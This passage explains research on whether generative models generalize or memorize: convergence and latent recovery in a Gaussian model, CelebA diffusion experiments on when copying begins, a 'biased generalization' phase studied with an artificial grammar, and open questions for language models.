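Even without shared bias, two models can agree closely and still miss the most important feature of the data. Maillard and Goldt prove this for zero-mean Gaussian data in d dimensions. The variance is 1 in every direction except one, where it is 1 + β. This dominant direction represents a factor that affects many coordinates at once, such as the lighting in a photograph.

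Their generative model estimates the covariance matrix Σ̂ from n training examples and turns a standard Gaussian vector z into the sample Σ̂^(1/2) z. They define three measures, each between 0 and 1:

- **Memorization, m,** is the cosine similarity between a generated sample and the most similar training example, ignoring its sign and averaging over z.
- **Convergence, q,** is the cosine similarity between the outputs of two separately trained models for the same z, also ignoring its sign and averaging over z. (In this example, q stands for this measure and not for the learned distribution.)
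- **Latent recovery, Q,** is the cosine similarity, again ignoring its sign, between the directions in which the two models have their greatest variance.

Memorization falls quickly as the number of training examples n grows. When the dimension d is very large, m is about √(2 log n / n), or roughly 0.3 for 100 examples. But low memorization does not mean that the model has learned much. With 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions, every output is a random mixture of the training examples that resembles none of them closely, and two such models trained on separate halves of the data have almost nothing in common.

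Convergence depends on the ratio n/d, so it takes a number of examples proportional to the dimension. Latent recovery stays at zero until n exceeds d/β². Above that threshold,

Q = (β²n/d − 1) / (β + β²n/d).

For d = 1,000 and β = 0.5, the threshold is 1,000/0.25 = 4,000 examples. The formulas, which are exact in the limit of large n and d, give these values:

| Training examples per model | Convergence q | Latent recovery Q |
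|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 40,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

At 4,000 examples, the two models' outputs are almost the same, but their leading directions are unrelated to each other and to the true one. The leading direction is only one of 1,000, so it barely affects the similarity of whole outputs. If β is 4, the order is reversed, and the models begin to recover the true direction at about 63 examples, long before their outputs converge.

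Convergence tracks the KL divergence. Maillard and Goldt average over the model's samples instead of over true data, and they add a small constant s² to all variances. They prove that

−½ log q ≤ KL/d ≤ 2[1 + log(1 + 1/s²)](1 − q).

At q = 0.94, the lower bound is about 0.03 nats per coordinate, or 30 nats in total for d = 1,000. A model that is wrong only about the extra variance in the dominant direction has a KL divergence of just 0.04 nats, so this error barely changes a measure that adds up errors over all coordinates.

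Latent recovery tracks the maximum-sliced distance, which measures how much two distributions differ when projected onto the line where they differ most. This distance is an integral probability metric whose test functions are smooth and depend on a single projection. For these Gaussians, it equals half the largest difference in variance along any direction. As Q approaches 1, it shrinks in proportion to √(1 − Q).

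This link holds only for β above 1, so it does not apply to the example in the table. Missing a dominant direction with β = 0.5 contributes 0.25 to the distance. But with 4,000 examples, chance alone raises the estimated variance in some other direction from 1 to about 2.25, which contributes 0.62. A weak dominant factor can therefore go unnoticed under both distances.

### Tests on CelebA

The variance of photographs declines gradually from broad patterns to fine detail, unlike that of data with one dominant direction on a uniform background. The broad patterns are easy to learn, so when Maillard and Goldt fitted their Gaussian model to separate sets of CelebA faces, Q was already high with few images. This high value mostly reflected the general decline in variance.

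To remove this effect, they used a Fourier transform to split each image into waves of different frequencies and rescaled every frequency to the same variance. They then compared the two sets by the strongest pattern of correlation between frequencies in each. This adjusted measure, Q\*, rose sharply at a particular number of images, much as Q does in the theory.

As a check, they randomly shifted the waves in each image, which preserves the variance at each frequency but destroys the correlations between frequencies. Q\* then stayed near zero, while q and the original Q did not change. Agreement between the Gaussian models was therefore not evidence that the models had learned these correlations.

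They also trained diffusion models on separate sets of CelebA images and computed Q\* from the generated faces. Q\* again rose sharply with the number of training images, both for these faces and for the ones Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated. Q\* is a useful addition to the test, but it also compares two models with each other and not with p. If the network's design led both models to learn the same wrong pattern, Q\* would still be high.

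### Why memorization sets in late

The number of training images only partly explains when models memorize. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) studied how memorization depends on training time. They trained diffusion models on 128 to 32,768 grayscale CelebA faces at 32 by 32 pixels, and tracked FID and the share of generated images identified as copies by the nearest-neighbor ratio.

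With a network of 4 million parameters, FID reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of images. The model began copying training images only later, after roughly 300 steps per image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 2.5 million for 8,192. A larger training set therefore leaves a longer period in which the model produces good new images. By the same figures, there would be no such period with fewer than about 330 images.

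When Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set in every step, memorization still began at a time proportional to the number of images. All models had seen each image equally often at any given step, so the later onset with more training images can't be explained by the model seeing each one less often.

They explain this by splitting the function that minimizes the training loss into two parts. One part is smooth and nearly the same for any training set drawn from p. The other changes abruptly around individual training images, especially at low noise. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, so they learn the shared part early and the abrupt part much later.

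Bonnaire and colleagues derived these two stages mathematically for a two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed at random values. Training such a network on Gaussian data is a linear process whose speeds can be calculated exactly. The speeds fall into two separate groups, one giving a learning time that does not depend on the number of training examples, n, and the other giving a time proportional to n when the network has far more parameters than training examples.

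Doubling the width of the real networks roughly halved both the training time before they generated good images and the training time before they memorized. If the training set is large enough for a given network, the network cannot represent the memorizing solution, so even unlimited training does not produce copies. Bonnaire and colleagues tested networks with 1 to 16 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

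These results support the common practice of stopping training when the denoising error on held-out images (the test loss) is lowest. In the CelebA experiments, the test loss began to rise before copies appeared. This loss plays much the same role for diffusion models as held-out likelihood does for other models.

### Models that diverge while they improve

A model stopped at its lowest test loss can still depend on its particular training examples. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same setup as Bonnaire and colleagues to train 15 models, each on its own set of 1,024 CelebA faces. As training went on, the paper compared the outputs of every pair of models given the same noise.

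The models' outputs first became more alike, then began to diverge well before the test loss reached its minimum. By the time it did, two models could turn the same noise into clearly different faces, some of which shared features with the nearest training image. The nearest-neighbor ratio barely detected this, flagging fewer than one in 1,000 images on average at every point in training.

The denoisers themselves showed the same change. Early in training, two denoisers differed by the same amount on noisy training images as on noisy new images. After the outputs began to diverge, the difference depended on whether an image came from one of the training sets.

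Garnier-Brun and colleagues call this phase biased generalization. The bias here is toward the training examples, unlike the shared bias in the error formula. The test loss can still fall during this phase because a model can overshoot the right answer and end up closer to it than before. Suppose the right probability for some detail is 0.6, and two models both start at 0.5. One moves to 0.68 because the detail was common in its training set, and the other moves only to 0.52. Their expected log-losses fall from 0.693 to 0.687 and 0.686, but the gap between their probabilities grows from 0 to 0.16.

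The researchers built an artificial grammar to test this account against known answers. The grammar starts with one symbol and goes through four rounds, replacing every symbol with a pair in each round. This produces sequences of 16 symbols from an alphabet of six. Random weights set the probability of each replacement. Because the replacements form a tree, the belief propagation algorithm can compute the ideal denoiser's output exactly.

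Models trained on 12,000 sequences confirmed the bias in several ways:

- **Distance from the exact answer.** Two separately trained models began to diverge while each was still approaching the ideal denoiser.
- **Distance to the training set.** The researchers compared how close generated sequences and fresh sequences from the grammar were to their nearest training examples. The match was best well before the minimum of the test loss and then worsened.
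- **Recovery of training examples.** The researchers partly covered a sequence with noise and let the model restore it. At the minimum of the test loss, models restored training sequences more accurately than new ones. At the earlier point where the distances matched best, there was no such difference.

They also split the loss into two parts. The first measures how far the model's probabilities are from the exact ones. The second depends on which symbol happened to occur in the data and averages to zero over new sequences, so it does not affect the test loss. On the training sequences, the second part fell markedly during the biased phase, which shows the model was becoming overconfident about symbols it had been trained on.

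The proposed cause is that networks learn coarse features before fine ones. In the grammar, coarse features are relationships between nearby symbols, which appear many times in a training set of moderate size. Any two such sets give almost the same information about these relationships, so the models agree on them. Relationships across the whole sequence take more data to learn. Without enough data, each model approximates them from its own examples. These approximations still lower the test loss, but they differ between models.

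Garnier-Brun and colleagues tested this by comparing each network with exact denoisers that ignore long-range relationships to varying degrees. With 12,000 training sequences, the network came to resemble a denoiser that lacked only the longest-range relationships before the bias appeared. With 5,000 sequences, it got only as far as resembling a denoiser that ignores more of these relationships, and the biased phase was longer. With 70,000, it came close to the full ideal denoiser, and the bias was negligible.

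This effect does not require neural networks. The researchers also built a simple model with no training, which spreads probability around each training sequence, with one setting that controls how tightly. The setting with the lowest test loss again placed samples too close to the training data.

This result complicates the use of agreement as a measure of generalization. On the grammar, models at the minimum test loss agreed with each other less than they had earlier in training, but they were closer to the true distribution p. Stopping at the point of greatest agreement would therefore give a worse approximation of p. It may still be the better choice for medical records or other private data, where any bias toward individual training examples is a concern.

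### Text models

None of these experiments tested an autoregressive language model. The grammar produces sequences of only 16 symbols, and the models trained on them were diffusion models. Garnier-Brun and colleagues leave open whether autoregressive models have the same biased phase, and Maillard and Goldt describe the extension to text generation as perhaps the most important open question from their work.

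The comparison may be fairly easy to set up. An evaluator could give two separately trained models the same beginning of a document and compare their next-token probabilities, without any shared noise. But it is unclear how much training text the models would need before they agreed, or whether they could agree on common words and phrases while missing something important, as the Gaussian models miss the dominant direction.

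Separating the training data is also harder for text. Kadkhodaie and colleagues could remove near-duplicate faces by comparing pixels, but two halves of a large text collection would still share many passages. Two language models could then agree because both had memorized the same text.
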